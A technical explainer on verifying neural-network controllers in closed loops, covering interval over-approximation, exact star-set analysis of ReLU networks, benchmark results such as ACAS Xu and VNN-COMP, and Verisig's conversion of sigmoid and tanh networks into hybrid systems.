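# Exact and approximate verification of neural-network controllers: ReLU, sigmoid and tanh

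## The closed loop, and what it means to verify it

A neural-network controller is a neural network that steers a physical system. At regular intervals it takes in measurements, such as the speed of a car and the distance to the car ahead, and returns a command, such as an acceleration. Engineers train the network, for instance through reinforcement learning or by having it imitate a conventional controller. Verifying the controller means proving mathematically that the system stays out of dangerous states, whatever allowed state it starts from.

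Simulation cannot supply that proof, because a range of initial states contains infinitely many points and each simulation follows only one. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) adds that a network which performs well on a large sample of inputs may still fail on new ones. Verification tools therefore propagate whole sets of states through the system.

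Some tools compute the exact set of states that the system can reach. Others compute a larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set contains no dangerous state, neither does the exact one, so the proof of safety is as good as an exact one. The disadvantage of using a larger set is that the tool fails to prove some true statements. An approximation that fits the controller well but has no guaranteed limit on its error proves nothing.

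### One turn of the loop

The physical system under control is called the plant. Its state x is a list of numbers, such as positions, speeds and angles, and its control input u is the command from the network. The plant follows a differential equation, dx/dt = f(x, u), in continuous time, or a difference equation, x' = f(x, u), in discrete time, where x' is the next state. The closed loop is the plant and controller together, with the controller computing u from x and u affecting how x changes.

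*ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019), a method for verifying such loops, describes the cycle for a control period of length δ. At time iδ the network reads the state x(iδ) and computes u = κ(x(iδ)), where κ is the function the network represents. The control input keeps this value until time (i+1)δ, while the plant moves along dx/dt = f(x, u). Then the network reads the new state and the cycle repeats. This arrangement is called sample-and-hold, or zero-order hold.

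*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. One of its twelve problems, adaptive cruise control, gives an idea of the scale. The controlled car's position x, speed v and acceleration a obey dx/dt = v, dv/dt = a and da/dt = −2a + 2u − 0.0001v², where u is the acceleration command that the network outputs and the last term is air drag. The network has five layers of 20 neurons. Every 0.1 seconds it receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed. The lead car starts anywhere between positions 90 and 110, and the controlled car between 10 and 11. The lead car suddenly slows down, and a tool has to prove that for five seconds, or 50 turns of the loop, the distance between the cars never drops below 10 + 1.4v, which is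 52 at a speed of 30.

Small changes in the model change what a proof is about. One tool in the competition, immrax, supports only continuous feedback, so it analyses the benchmarks as if the network updated its command at every instant. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) instead uses a discrete-time model with next state x' = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)δ, where F describes how the plant moves by itself, the matrix B describes how the control input enters, and ε is a bounded disturbance. In the competition, such formulas are derived from differential equations by forward Euler integration, which follows the current rate of change in a straight line for one time step δ. A proof about the resulting difference equation does not automatically carry over to the original differential equation.

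Most of the controllers are feedforward networks, in which numbers pass through a sequence of layers in one direction. A layer takes the previous layer's output vector z and returns a(Wz + b), where W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of offsets, and a is the activation function, which acts on each entry separately. The last layer often omits the activation function. Verification starts after training, so every weight is known and fixed.

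### Three activation functions

Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, name these as the most common choices:

- ReLU (rectified linear unit): ReLU(z) = max(0, z)
- sigmoid: σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
- hyperbolic tangent: tanh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z)) / (e^z + e^(−z))

ReLU is piecewise linear, returning 0 when its input z is negative and z otherwise, and a ReLU network is piecewise linear too. In a network with two inputs, each first-layer neuron computes w·x + b and returns the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The line w·x + b = 0 separates the inputs for which the neuron is on from those for which it is off. Together, the lines from the first-layer neurons divide the plane into regions. No first-layer neuron switches inside a region, so the layer is linear there ("linear" allows an added constant throughout this subject). A second-layer neuron therefore receives a linear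 function in each region, and its own on/off boundary is straight there, bending only where it crosses a first-layer line.

*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) gives an example with three neurons in the first layer and one in the second. The first-layer neurons define three lines, which form seven regions. The bent boundary of the fourth neuron runs through six of these regions and splits each in two, making 13. With more than two inputs, the lines become hyperplanes and the regions are polyhedra. Within a bounded box of inputs, the regions are polytopes, which are bounded solids with flat faces. On each polytope the network is a single linear function, which is easy to analyse, but the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the input dimension and the size of the network.

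Sigmoid and tanh have no linear pieces. The slope of tanh at z is 1 − tanh²(z), and that of the sigmoid is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). Both slopes change continuously, and neither is constant on any interval. Tanh is close to the line z near zero and almost flat far from zero, but it is never exactly linear. Dividing the input space more finely makes the curve easier to enclose, but every piece is still curved.

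### Two toy loops

Two very small loops illustrate most of what follows. In both, the state x is a single number, the plant is x' = x + u, and the initial state can be anywhere in [−1, 1].

The first loop has a ReLU controller with two hidden neurons, u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first term is −x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, while the second is −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. So u = −x for every x, and the next state is always x − x = 0.

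In the second loop the controller is u = −tanh(x), so x' = x − tanh(x). The slope of x' is tanh²(x), which is never negative, so x' takes its smallest and largest values at the ends of the interval. At x = 1 the next state is 1 − 0.762 = 0.238, and at x = −1 it is −0.238. The next state can therefore be anything from about −0.238 to 0.238.

### Reachable sets and what encloses them

A state is reachable at time t if the closed loop arrives there at time t from some allowed initial state. The reachable set at time t is the set of all such states. In the toy loops, the reachable sets after one step are {0} and about [−0.238, 0.238].

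Most requirements on a controller can be stated in terms of these sets. Akinwande and colleagues distinguish an avoid property, which requires that the reachable set does not overlap the set of unsafe states at any step, from a reach property, which requires that every trajectory enters a goal set at some step within the time horizon. The cruise-control problem asks for an avoid property, while another competition problem, in which a model car must arrive at a target within ten seconds, asks for a reach property.

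Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) note in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* that computing the exact reachable set is not tractable for a general nonlinear plant with a neural controller. They instead compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the reachable set and possibly other states. If the over-approximation never contains an unsafe state, the loop avoids the unsafe states, and if it lies inside the goal set, the loop has reached the goal.

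The simplest over-approximation comes from interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of numbers. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d]. In the first toy loop, interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] for both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and therefore [−1, 1] for u. Adding the range of x gives [−2, 2] for the next state. In the second loop, u lies in about [−0.762, 0.762], and adding the range of x gives about [−1.762, 1.762] for the next state.

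| Loop | True next set | Range of u | Interval result for x' |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | {0} | [−1, 1] | [−2, 2] |
| u = −tanh(x) | about [−0.238, 0.238] | about [−0.762, 0.762] | about [−1.76, 1.76] |

Both results contain the true set, but both are loose. The ranges for u are exact, so all of the excess comes from the addition, which ignores that u depends on x. Reaching the upper end of [−2, 2] requires x = 1 and u = 1 together, but the controller outputs u = −1 when x = 1. Jafarpour and colleagues explain that feeding the network's full output range into the plant treats the controller as an adversary that can pick the worst command in that range for every state. This treats a controller that pushes the state back towards zero the same as one that pushes it away. Removing the error requires a description of the controller that keeps the link between x and u, and a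 more accurate range for u does not help.

Conservatism is the amount by which an over-approximation exceeds the true set. Suppose the unsafe states of the toy loops are those beyond 1.5 in either direction. Both loops are safe by a wide margin after one step, but interval arithmetic cannot prove it for either. If the unsafe states begin at 2.5 instead, the same intervals are enough to prove both loops safe for that step. A proof can tolerate more conservatism when the system stays farther from the unsafe states.

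### Sound, complete and exact

A verification method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe. Every method that works with a true over-approximation is sound, even one as crude as interval arithmetic.

The second toy loop shows where soundness can fail. Replacing tanh(x) with the line x, which fits it closely near zero, makes the next state appear to be x − x = 0 from every start. A tool that relied on this fit would report that the state always lands within 0.1 of zero, which is false because x = 1 leads to 0.238. Adding an error bound to the line makes the result sound. On [−1, 1], x and tanh(x) never differ by more than 0.24, so tanh(x) lies in x + [−0.24, 0.24] and the next state x − tanh(x) lies in [−0.24, 0.24]. This interval is nearly as tight as possible. An error bound of 0.5 would also be sound but would give a wider interval. Huang and colleagues state the same condition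 for their method, whose output contains the true reachable set provided that, at every step, the error bound on the controller and the enclosure of the plant's motion are both valid.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a tool that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. A sound method is also complete if it always ends with a definite and correct answer. Liu and colleagues divide this into two requirements, completeness proper (no "unknown", and no false report of a violation) and termination after finitely many steps.

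Exact analysis computes the reachable set itself, so it is both sound and complete for the model under analysis. That model may still differ from the deployed program, as *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows. Akinwande and colleagues explain that, for networks in isolation, leading tools instead start from loose bounds and recover completeness by splitting. Wherever the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the tool divides the input set, or treats the on and off cases of a neuron separately, and computes new bounds for each part.

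### Three possible verdicts

Sasaki and colleagues class each result in their competition report as verified, falsified or unknown. "Verified" means that the tool has proved the requirement. "Falsified" means that it has found a counterexample, an allowed initial state from which the loop breaks the requirement. "Unknown" means that it has done neither, so the loop may or may not be safe.

An over-approximation can prove that a system is safe but cannot, on its own, prove that it is unsafe, because any overlap with the unsafe states may contain only states the system cannot reach. In the verification toolbox *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020), the exact solver returns "safe", or "unsafe" with the set of all initial states that lead to a violation. The approximate solvers therefore return only "safe" or "uncertain", and when the result is uncertain, NNV runs simulations to search for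 a counterexample. The toolbox CORA simulates first. If a random run violates the requirement, CORA recomputes that run with set-based methods before it reports a violation, because an ordinary simulation is not sound.

The "unknown" results in the competition show conservatism in practice. In one problem, a spacecraft approaches another and must respect a speed limit for 40 seconds. CORA's simulations look stable, but the set it computes grows far too large, and after 95 seconds of computing it returns "unknown", even though the spacecraft may well be safe.

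Tran and colleagues measured the trade-off between precision and time on 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, analyzed without a plant. For one safety property, their exact method settled all 45 cases in 1,371 seconds. An approximate version settled 29 in 52 seconds, and a coarser method based on zonotopes, a kind of symmetric polytope, settled two in three seconds. A closed loop is harder to verify because each step starts from the set computed in the previous step, including any excess introduced by approximation.

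### Four approaches

Exact analysis splits a ReLU network into its linear pieces and propagates each one as a star set, a representation of polytopes that expresses the state and control input in the same variables. NNV does this for discrete-time linear plants.

The sigmoid solves a quadratic differential equation. Ivanov and colleagues use this fact to rewrite the network as a hybrid system (a model that mixes differential equations with sudden jumps), so that existing tools can analyze the plant and controller together.

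A third group of methods, including ReachNN, replaces the network on the current set of states with a polynomial in x plus an interval that must contain the approximation error.

Linear relaxation encloses each activation function between a lower and an upper straight line, then combines these lines into linear bounds on the output of the network or the whole loop. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*.

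## Exact analysis of ReLU controllers, one linear piece at a time

A linear function maps a polytope to another polytope. When the plant is linear, a verifier can therefore compute the exact reachable set by passing polytopes through each linear piece of the ReLU controller and then through the plant. It returns "unknown" only when it runs out of time or memory.

For an unsafe loop, the analysis also gives the complete set of initial states that lead to a violation. An engineer can exclude those states from the controller's operating conditions or use them as training data.

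### Polytopes as star sets

The verifier has to store polytopes in a form it can process efficiently over many layers. One option is a list of inequalities, Hx ≤ g. Cutting such a polytope with a plane only adds an inequality, but passing it through a layer takes a lot of computation, because the weight matrix mixes the coordinates and the verifier has to derive new inequalities for the result. Exact procedures for this step typically have doubly exponential complexity, as Entesari and Fazlyab note in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022). A list of corners is easy to pass through a layer but difficult to cut. NNV's older polyhedron method converts back and forth between the two forms, and Tran and colleagues count these conversions among the main reasons it scales badly.

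A star set describes its points indirectly. It has a centre c, basis vectors v₁, …, vₘ and a predicate, which is a list of linear constraints Cα ≤ d on the weights α = (α₁, …, αₘ). The star contains every point

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

whose weights satisfy the predicate. A square with corners at (±1, ±1), for example, has centre (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the predicate −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1. Any bounded polytope is a star, with the origin as centre, the coordinate directions as basis vectors and the polytope's own inequalities as predicate.

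Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family*, give a compact formal account of the operations on stars. To apply a layer's weights and offsets, Wx + b, the verifier replaces the centre with Wc + b and each basis vector v with Wv. This takes a few matrix multiplications and leaves the predicate alone. To keep only the points with h·x ≤ g, it substitutes the formula for x and obtains one new constraint on the weights, (h·V)α ≤ g − h·c, where V is the matrix with the basis vectors as columns. The centre and basis vectors stay the same. A star is empty exactly when no α satisfies its predicate, which a linear program can check. (A linear program optimises a linear function under linear constraints, and solvers handle large ones quickly.)

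Neither operation changes which network input α corresponds to. If α = (0.3, −0.5) gives a certain input, the same α also gives each layer's output for that input.

### One ReLU step

Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, use these operations to compute a network's exact output set. In each layer, the algorithm first applies the weights and offsets and then handles the neurons one at a time. For neuron i it solves two linear programs to find the smallest and largest value of xᵢ in the star. What happens next depends on this range:

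- If the range has no negative values, ReLU changes nothing and the star stays as it is.
- If the range has no positive values, the output is always 0, so the algorithm sets entry i to zero in the centre and in every basis vector.
- If the range crosses zero, the algorithm cuts the star in two. It keeps the part with xᵢ ≥ 0 and flattens the part with xᵢ < 0 by setting entry i to zero.

Applying the step to the first coordinate of the square keeps the right half and flattens the left half into the segment from (0, −1) to (0, 1). Each resulting star then goes through the remaining neurons and layers independently, so multiple cores can process the stars in parallel.

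Much of the computation goes into finding the ranges. NNV solves fewer linear programs by first estimating each range from the bounds on the individual weights αⱼ, which needs only arithmetic. If the estimated range lies on one side of zero, NNV doesn't need to solve linear programs for the exact range.

Antal and colleagues extend the same procedure to other piecewise linear functions, including the unit step and leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small factor instead of setting them to zero. They also cover "hard" versions of tanh and the sigmoid, which replace the curve with a straight slope between two flat ends. A designer who wants bounded commands and an exact analysis can therefore train with hard tanh, but swapping it into a network already trained with smooth tanh would change the controller.

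### The first toy loop

The first toy loop is x' = x + u, with u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The initial star has centre 0, a single basis vector 1 and the predicate −1 ≤ α ≤ 1, so α is the initial state.

The inputs to the two neurons are α and −α. The first ranges over [−1, 1] and crosses zero, so the star splits at α = 0. The second neuron's input is never positive where α ≥ 0 and always positive where α < 0, so it causes no further split. The analysis ends with two stars out of a possible four.

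| Piece | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | u | x' = x + u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 | α | 0 | −α | 0 |
| −1 ≤ α < 0 | 0 | −α | −α | 0 |

Both stars have centre 0 and basis vector 0, so the reachable set is {0}, where interval arithmetic gave [−2, 2].

Splitting alone would not have achieved this. On the first piece, x lies in [0, 1] and u lies in [−1, 0], so adding the ranges gives [−1, 1]. The terms cancel only because the star expresses x and u in terms of the same α.

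A small change to the plant shows how the method finds every unsafe initial state. Suppose the actuator is twice as strong, so that x' = x + 2u, and that states above 0.5 are unsafe. Then x' = −α on both pieces. Adding the constraint −α > 0.5 empties the first star and leaves −1 ≤ α < −0.5 in the second. Since α is the initial state, the loop fails from exactly the initial states in [−1, −0.5).

Tran and colleagues prove the general result for networks. The verifier adds the unsafe condition to each output star's predicate, discards the stars that become empty, and combines each remaining predicate with the centre and basis vectors of the original input star. In one test on a collision-avoidance network, 60 of the 421 output stars reached the unsafe region, and the verifier constructed the complete set of unsafe inputs in 0.99 seconds, not counting the time to compute the stars.

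### Closing the loop without losing anything

Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, extend the method to closed loops with a discrete-time linear plant, x' = Ax + Bu. One turn of the loop starts from a state star with centre c, basis matrix V and predicate P. The network turns it into several control stars, where star j has centre cⱼ, basis matrix Vⱼ and predicate Pⱼ. All of them use the same weights α as the state star. Each control star then gives one star of next states:

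- centre: Ac + Bcⱼ
- basis matrix: AV + BVⱼ
- predicate: Pⱼ

Pⱼ consists of the constraints in P and those added by the splits, so it selects exactly the states for which the network uses linear piece j. Within that piece, each α pairs a state with the command the network computes for it. The union of the new stars is therefore the exact set of next states. The same argument applies at every step, so the whole sequence is exact.

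The older polyhedron method also computes the exact set of commands, but it stores states and commands as separate polyhedra. To get the next states, it has to add every command to every state (a Minkowski sum), which is the same error that interval arithmetic introduced in the toy loop.

Entesari and Fazlyab also avoid the Minkowski sum, but they do it by turning the whole loop into a single ReLU network. Since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), extra neurons can carry the state unchanged through every layer while the controller's neurons compute the command. A final linear layer combines the state and the command into the next state. Chained copies of this network represent several time steps of the loop as a function of the initial state. Any complete verifier for ReLU networks can then decide a safety question about the loop, but the network gets deeper with every time step.

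Both constructions need a linear or piecewise linear plant, because a nonlinear plant generally maps a polytope to a shape that no finite collection of stars represents exactly. Tran and colleagues handle nonlinear plants by enclosing the plant's motion with zonotopes from the CORA toolbox, so the result is an over-approximation.

### How the stars multiply

Each neuron can double the number of stars, so a network with N neurons can produce up to 2^N of them. In a closed loop, each star is a starting set for the next control step, so the limit after k steps is 2^(Nk). Each star's predicate can also gain up to one constraint per neuron at every step.

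Actual star counts are far lower, because many neurons do not cross zero on a given star. The collision-avoidance networks in NNV's tests have 300 neurons, which would allow about 10^90 stars. For one property, Tran and colleagues counted between 88 and 70,631 stars per network, with running times from 1.8 to 399 seconds. The networks all had the same architecture, so size alone does not predict the star count or running time.

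Exact analysis is harder when the input has many dimensions. The tests in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis* include five networks that classify 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. For the smallest, with 140 neurons, the exact method proved that the classification stays the same when every pixel changes by up to 0.0058, but it ran out of memory for larger changes. For the other four, with 250 to 4,000 neurons, it reached the one-hour time limit.

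Merging the stars after every turn stops the growth but makes the analysis inexact. Suppose the reachable states are the points (x, |x|) for x between −1 and 1, which form a V made of two straight segments. Their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them, is a filled triangle that includes (0, 0.5), a state the system never reaches.

Tran, Cai and colleagues judged that the convex hull would take too much computation, so they use the interval hull, the smallest box around the stars, which requires only linear programs. For the V, this is the box [−1, 1] × [0, 1], which has twice the area of the triangle. A box also loses any link between the state variables, such as high speeds occurring only at long distances. Because the next turn starts from a new box with new weights, the verifier can no longer trace an unsafe state back to the initial states that cause it. Within each turn,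 however, the stars still pair every state with its own command, so the merged method avoids the worst error of the polyhedron method.

### The emergency-braking study

Tran, Cai and colleagues tested both versions on a car approaching a stationary obstacle. They trained the controller by reinforcement learning in the driving simulator CARLA, penalising it for colliding and for stopping too far from the obstacle. The network takes the distance d and speed v as inputs, has hidden layers of 50 and 30 ReLU neurons, and outputs a braking force. In a sample run, the car started 97.3 metres away at 92 km/h and stopped 1.88 metres from the obstacle after 8.5 seconds.

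The verification model of the car is d' = d − vΔt and v' = v + uΔt, where Δt is 1/15 of a second and u is the acceleration. The controller outputs a force, so a second network with 80 neurons converts the force and the current speed into an acceleration. The force itself depends on the speed, so a method that treats these two inputs as independent includes combinations that never occur. This makes the loop a demanding test of whether a method tracks the dependencies between variables.

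With initial distances from 97 to 97.5 metres and speeds from 25.2 to 25.5 m/s, the polyhedron and interval methods produced uselessly large sets after two time steps. The exact star method completed 50 steps. The version that merges the stars into a box stayed almost identical to the exact result for 45 steps and showed a very small error in the last five. It was also much faster over long horizons:

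| Time steps | Exact stars | Merged stars |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 s | 10 s |
| 10 | 32 s | 21 s |
| 20 | 163 s | 43 s |
| 30 | 400 s | 64 s |
| 40 | 532 s | 83 s |
| 50 | 831 s | 104 s |

The faster method would have been good enough here, but the exact result was still valuable because it was needed to measure how little error the merging added. That error was small for this loop with a narrow range of initial states, but it may be larger for other loops.

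Checking the safety requirement still involved some approximation. The requirement compares the time to collision, assuming the current acceleration continues, with the time the car needs to stop under full braking. The time to collision is a nonlinear function of distance, speed and acceleration, so Tran and colleagues computed a range for it at each step instead of its exact set of values. Their check returns only "safe" or "uncertain", even when the stars are exact. For the initial states above, it proved safety for 60 steps, or four seconds, while stopping from 25 m/s under full braking takes about two seconds.

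They then looked for the highest safe speed at each distance by raising the speed until the check returned "uncertain". They could prove safety over 50 steps up to 4 m/s for distances of 10 to 20 metres, up to 10 m/s for 40 to 50 metres, and up to 26 m/s for 90 to 100 metres. The search shows only where the proof succeeds, although the abstract presents the result as the entire safe region. By the study's own formula, full braking from 15 m/s takes v²/25 = 9 metres, so a car 10 metres away could stop from well above 4 m/s. The proven limit may be lower because the controller brakes too gently or because the check is approximate. The complete set of unsafe initial states would show which, but they did not compute it.

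### The same case distinction inside a solver

A verifier can also reason about the on and off cases of each neuron without computing any reachable set. Reluplex and its successor Marabou are satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers. They search for values that satisfy logical and arithmetic conditions describing the network, the allowed inputs and an unsafe output. A neuron with input z and output y contributes the condition "either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0". Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the network is safe.

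Reluplex saves work by postponing the choice between a neuron's on and off cases. It adapts the simplex method for linear programs, lets some ReLU conditions fail temporarily, and tries to repair them. It treats the two cases separately only when the repairs for a neuron keep failing.

Mixed-integer programming writes the choice as a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. If z is known to lie between l < 0 and u > 0, four linear inequalities describe the neuron:

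y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

The inequalities force y = z when δ = 1 and y = 0 when δ = 0. A general-purpose solver finds the worst possible output by branching on the δ variables. If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, the inequalities describe a triangle around the ReLU function instead of the function itself. NNV's approximate star method uses the same triangle to avoid splitting.

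All of these methods take exponential time in the worst case, because the underlying problem is NP-complete. A solver can stop at the first counterexample, which saves time if one is enough. Exact stars instead give all the counterexamples, and a verifier can reuse the stars to check other properties on the same inputs.

### The comparison on 45 networks

The collision-avoidance networks belong to a family of 45 called ACAS Xu, the usual test case for these methods. Each has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each, and five outputs. Each output is the score for one possible advisory, and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen. Property 3 requires that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score in a certain range of encounters.

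In their NNV paper, Tran and colleagues used four processor cores to run several tools on properties 3 and 4 for all 45 networks. Property 3 holds for 42 of the networks and fails for the other three.

| Method | Property 3: settled | Property 3: time | Property 4: settled | Property 4: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 45 | 28,454 s | 45 | 11,880 s |
| Marabou | 45 | 19,466 s | 45 | 8,470 s |
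| Exact stars | 45 | 1,371 s | 45 | 470 s |
| ReluVal | 45 | 416 s | 45 | 27 s |
| Approximate stars | 29 | 52 s | 32 | 19 s |

Approximate stars proved safety in every case they settled. For property 3, they left 16 networks undecided: the three unsafe ones and 13 safe ones.

Exact stars were about 21 times faster than Reluplex on property 3, but some of this advantage comes from parallel computing. In the earlier star-set paper, verifying one network took 790 seconds with exact stars on a single core and 653 seconds with Reluplex. With ten cores, exact stars took 80 seconds.

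ReluVal computes interval bounds that track how each neuron depends on the inputs. When the bounds are too loose, it splits the input region and tries again. Like exact stars, it settled every case, but it was three times faster on property 3 and 17 times faster on property 4. Computing the exact reachable set is therefore unnecessary when the goal is only a definite verdict.

### Complete verifiers in 2025 and 2026

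These running times are now out of date. The yearly competition for neural network verifiers, VNN-COMP, uses 186 ACAS Xu problems, which cover ten properties, each checked on one or more of the 45 networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) note in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds per problem.

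*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that alpha-beta-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 problems, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. Two tools based on star sets came close. nnenum solved 183 but also gave one penalized answer, and NNV solved 177.

The best tools work more like ReluVal than like exact stars. They use branch and bound, which alternates between bounding and splitting, and run it on a graphics processor. The overall winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It still uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, while NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, continues the SMT approach.

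Even NNV, which came fifth, now runs exact star-set analysis only after simulation has found no counterexample and increasingly precise approximations have failed. Vibecheck, which came second, combines star sets with most of the other techniques. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

Complete verifiers still run out of time on some problems. Ladner and colleagues describe a new benchmark based on six image classifiers whose training was meant to make them provably robust. The benchmark's developers ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 60,000 questions about these networks, and 2,994 remained open after 1,000 seconds each. For the hardest network, 14% remained open. The competition winner settled 38 of the 60 questions selected for the competition.

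These results are for networks without a plant. Unrolling the loop, as Entesari and Fazlyab do, lets the same tools handle linear plants, but the networks become large. The braking loop has about 160 hidden neurons per turn, so 50 turns have about 8,000, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network.

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) stores the pieces more compactly by using hybrid zonotopes, sets described partly by on/off variables, so that a single set can represent many polytopes. The method ranks the ReLU neurons by how much error the triangle approximation would add, treats the worst ones exactly, within a budget, and approximates the rest. If the budget covers every neuron, the reachable sets are exact and the safety check is conclusive whether it passes or fails. With a smaller budget, only a successful check is conclusive.

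## Turning sigmoid and tanh controllers into hybrid systems

Exact analysis with star sets needs a linear plant, but a quadrotor, for example, is nonlinear because its acceleration depends on the tangent of its tilt angle. Before neural controllers became common, researchers had built verification tools for nonlinear plants, including those that switch between several sets of equations. These tools accept differential equations, conditions and jumps, but not neural networks.

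Ivanov and colleagues designed Verisig, which rewrites a sigmoid or tanh network as a hybrid system and joins it to the plant's model. It can therefore work with any plant model that an existing hybrid-system tool accepts.

### What a hybrid system consists of

A hybrid system has a finite number of modes and continuous variables. A bouncing ball is a simple example with one mode. Its height h and speed v follow dh/dt = v and dv/dt = −9.81 as long as h ≥ 0. When the ball reaches h = 0 while falling, v jumps to −0.8v, and the ball rises again.

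Formally, a hybrid system is a tuple (X, X₀, F, E, I, G, R, O):

- X is the state space. A state consists of a mode and a value for each continuous variable.
- X₀ is the set of initial states.
- F, the flow, gives each mode its differential equations.
- E lists the transitions, the pairs of modes between which the system can jump.
- I gives each mode an invariant, a condition that holds as long as the system stays in that mode.
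- G gives each transition a guard, a condition that must hold for the jump to happen.
- R gives each transition a reset, which assigns new values to the continuous variables.
- O is the observation function, which computes the measurements from the state.

For the ball, h ≥ 0 is the invariant, "h = 0 and v < 0" is the guard, and the change from v to −0.8v is the reset.

### A neuron as a differential equation

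A sigmoid neuron with input z outputs σ(z), and the slope σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) depends only on this output. The slope describes how the output changes with the input, but the variables of a hybrid system change with time. Ivanov and colleagues therefore introduce an artificial time t that runs from 0 to 1, and multiply the input by it. The new function is g(t) = σ(tz). By the chain rule,

dg/dt = z·g·(1 − g), with g(0) = σ(0) = 0.5

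The input z stays fixed as t increases. At t = 1, g equals σ(z), the neuron's output, and the controller does not use the intermediate values. For z = 0.9, g rises from 0.5 to 0.711. For a negative z it falls below 0.5, and for z = 0 it stays at 0.5.

The sigmoid's exponential has disappeared, and the right-hand side is a polynomial. Tools for nonlinear hybrid systems handle polynomial differential equations well.

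For a tanh neuron, g(t) = tanh(tz) satisfies

dg/dt = z(1 − g²), with g(0) = 0

In the second toy loop, where u = −tanh(x) and x' = x + u, the neuron's input is the state x. The table shows how g evolves from three initial states.

| x | g at t = 0 | g at t = 0.5 | g at t = 1 | u | x' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.462 | 0.762 | −0.762 | 0.238 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.462 | −0.462 | 0.038 |
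| −1 | 0 | −0.462 | −0.762 | 0.762 | −0.238 |

While g changes, x stays in the hybrid system as a variable with derivative zero. Each final value of g therefore stays paired with the x that produced it, whereas interval arithmetic loses this pairing.

### One mode per layer

The same construction works for a whole network. Suppose the network has L layers, with a linear last layer and N neurons in each of the others. Each neuron needs two continuous variables, g for its changing value and z for its fixed input. The hybrid system also has a variable t for the artificial time and a variable u for the output. It has L + 1 modes, one for each layer plus a start mode q₀ that loads the network's input y.

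| Mode | Flow | Guard for leaving | Reset on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start mode | none | t = 0 | z becomes W₁y + b₁, g becomes 0.5 |
| Hidden layer i | dg/dt = z·g·(1 − g) for each neuron | t = 1 | z becomes Wᵢ₊₁g + bᵢ₊₁, g becomes 0.5, t becomes 0 |
| Last hidden layer | dg/dt = z·g·(1 − g) for each neuron | t = 1 | u becomes W_L·g + b_L |
| Output layer | none | | |

The resets compute the linear part of each layer from the values of g just before the jump. For a tanh network, g restarts at 0 instead of 0.5 and follows the tanh equation.

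Ivanov and colleagues illustrate the translation with a network that has two inputs and two hidden neurons:

u = 3σ(0.3y₁ + 0.2y₂ + 0.1) + 5σ(0.1y₁ + 0.5y₂ + 0.2)

Suppose y₁ lies in [2, 3] and y₂ in [1, 2]. For the input (2, 1), the first reset sets both values of z to 0.9. Both neurons' outputs then rise from 0.5 to 0.711, and the last reset gives u = 3 × 0.711 + 5 × 0.711 = 5.69. For (3, 2), the values of z are 1.4 and 1.5, and u is 6.49. All the weights are positive, so these two inputs give the smallest and largest outputs, and u ranges over [5.69, 6.49] in both the network and the hybrid system.

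Ivanov and colleagues prove that this translation is exact, meaning that for any set of inputs, the values u can take in the final mode are precisely the network's possible outputs. The proof goes layer by layer. At t = 1 in the first hidden mode, the variables g hold the first layer's outputs, the reset passes these to the second layer, and so on.

Each mode has only one way out, so every input takes the same path through the modes. A ten-layer network becomes a system with eleven modes, however many neurons it has, whereas a star passing through a ReLU network can split at every neuron. The hard part is now solving differential equations for a whole set of initial values, rather than handling a large number of pieces.

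### Connecting the network to the plant

Verisig, a translator written in Python, takes a trained network, a description of the plant as a hybrid system and the property to prove, and writes a model file for a verification tool. To connect the network to the plant, it adds a transition from each plant mode to the network's start mode and another from the network's last mode back to the plant. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2019), in *Demo*, call these "glue" transitions. Their resets can also rescale the network's inputs.

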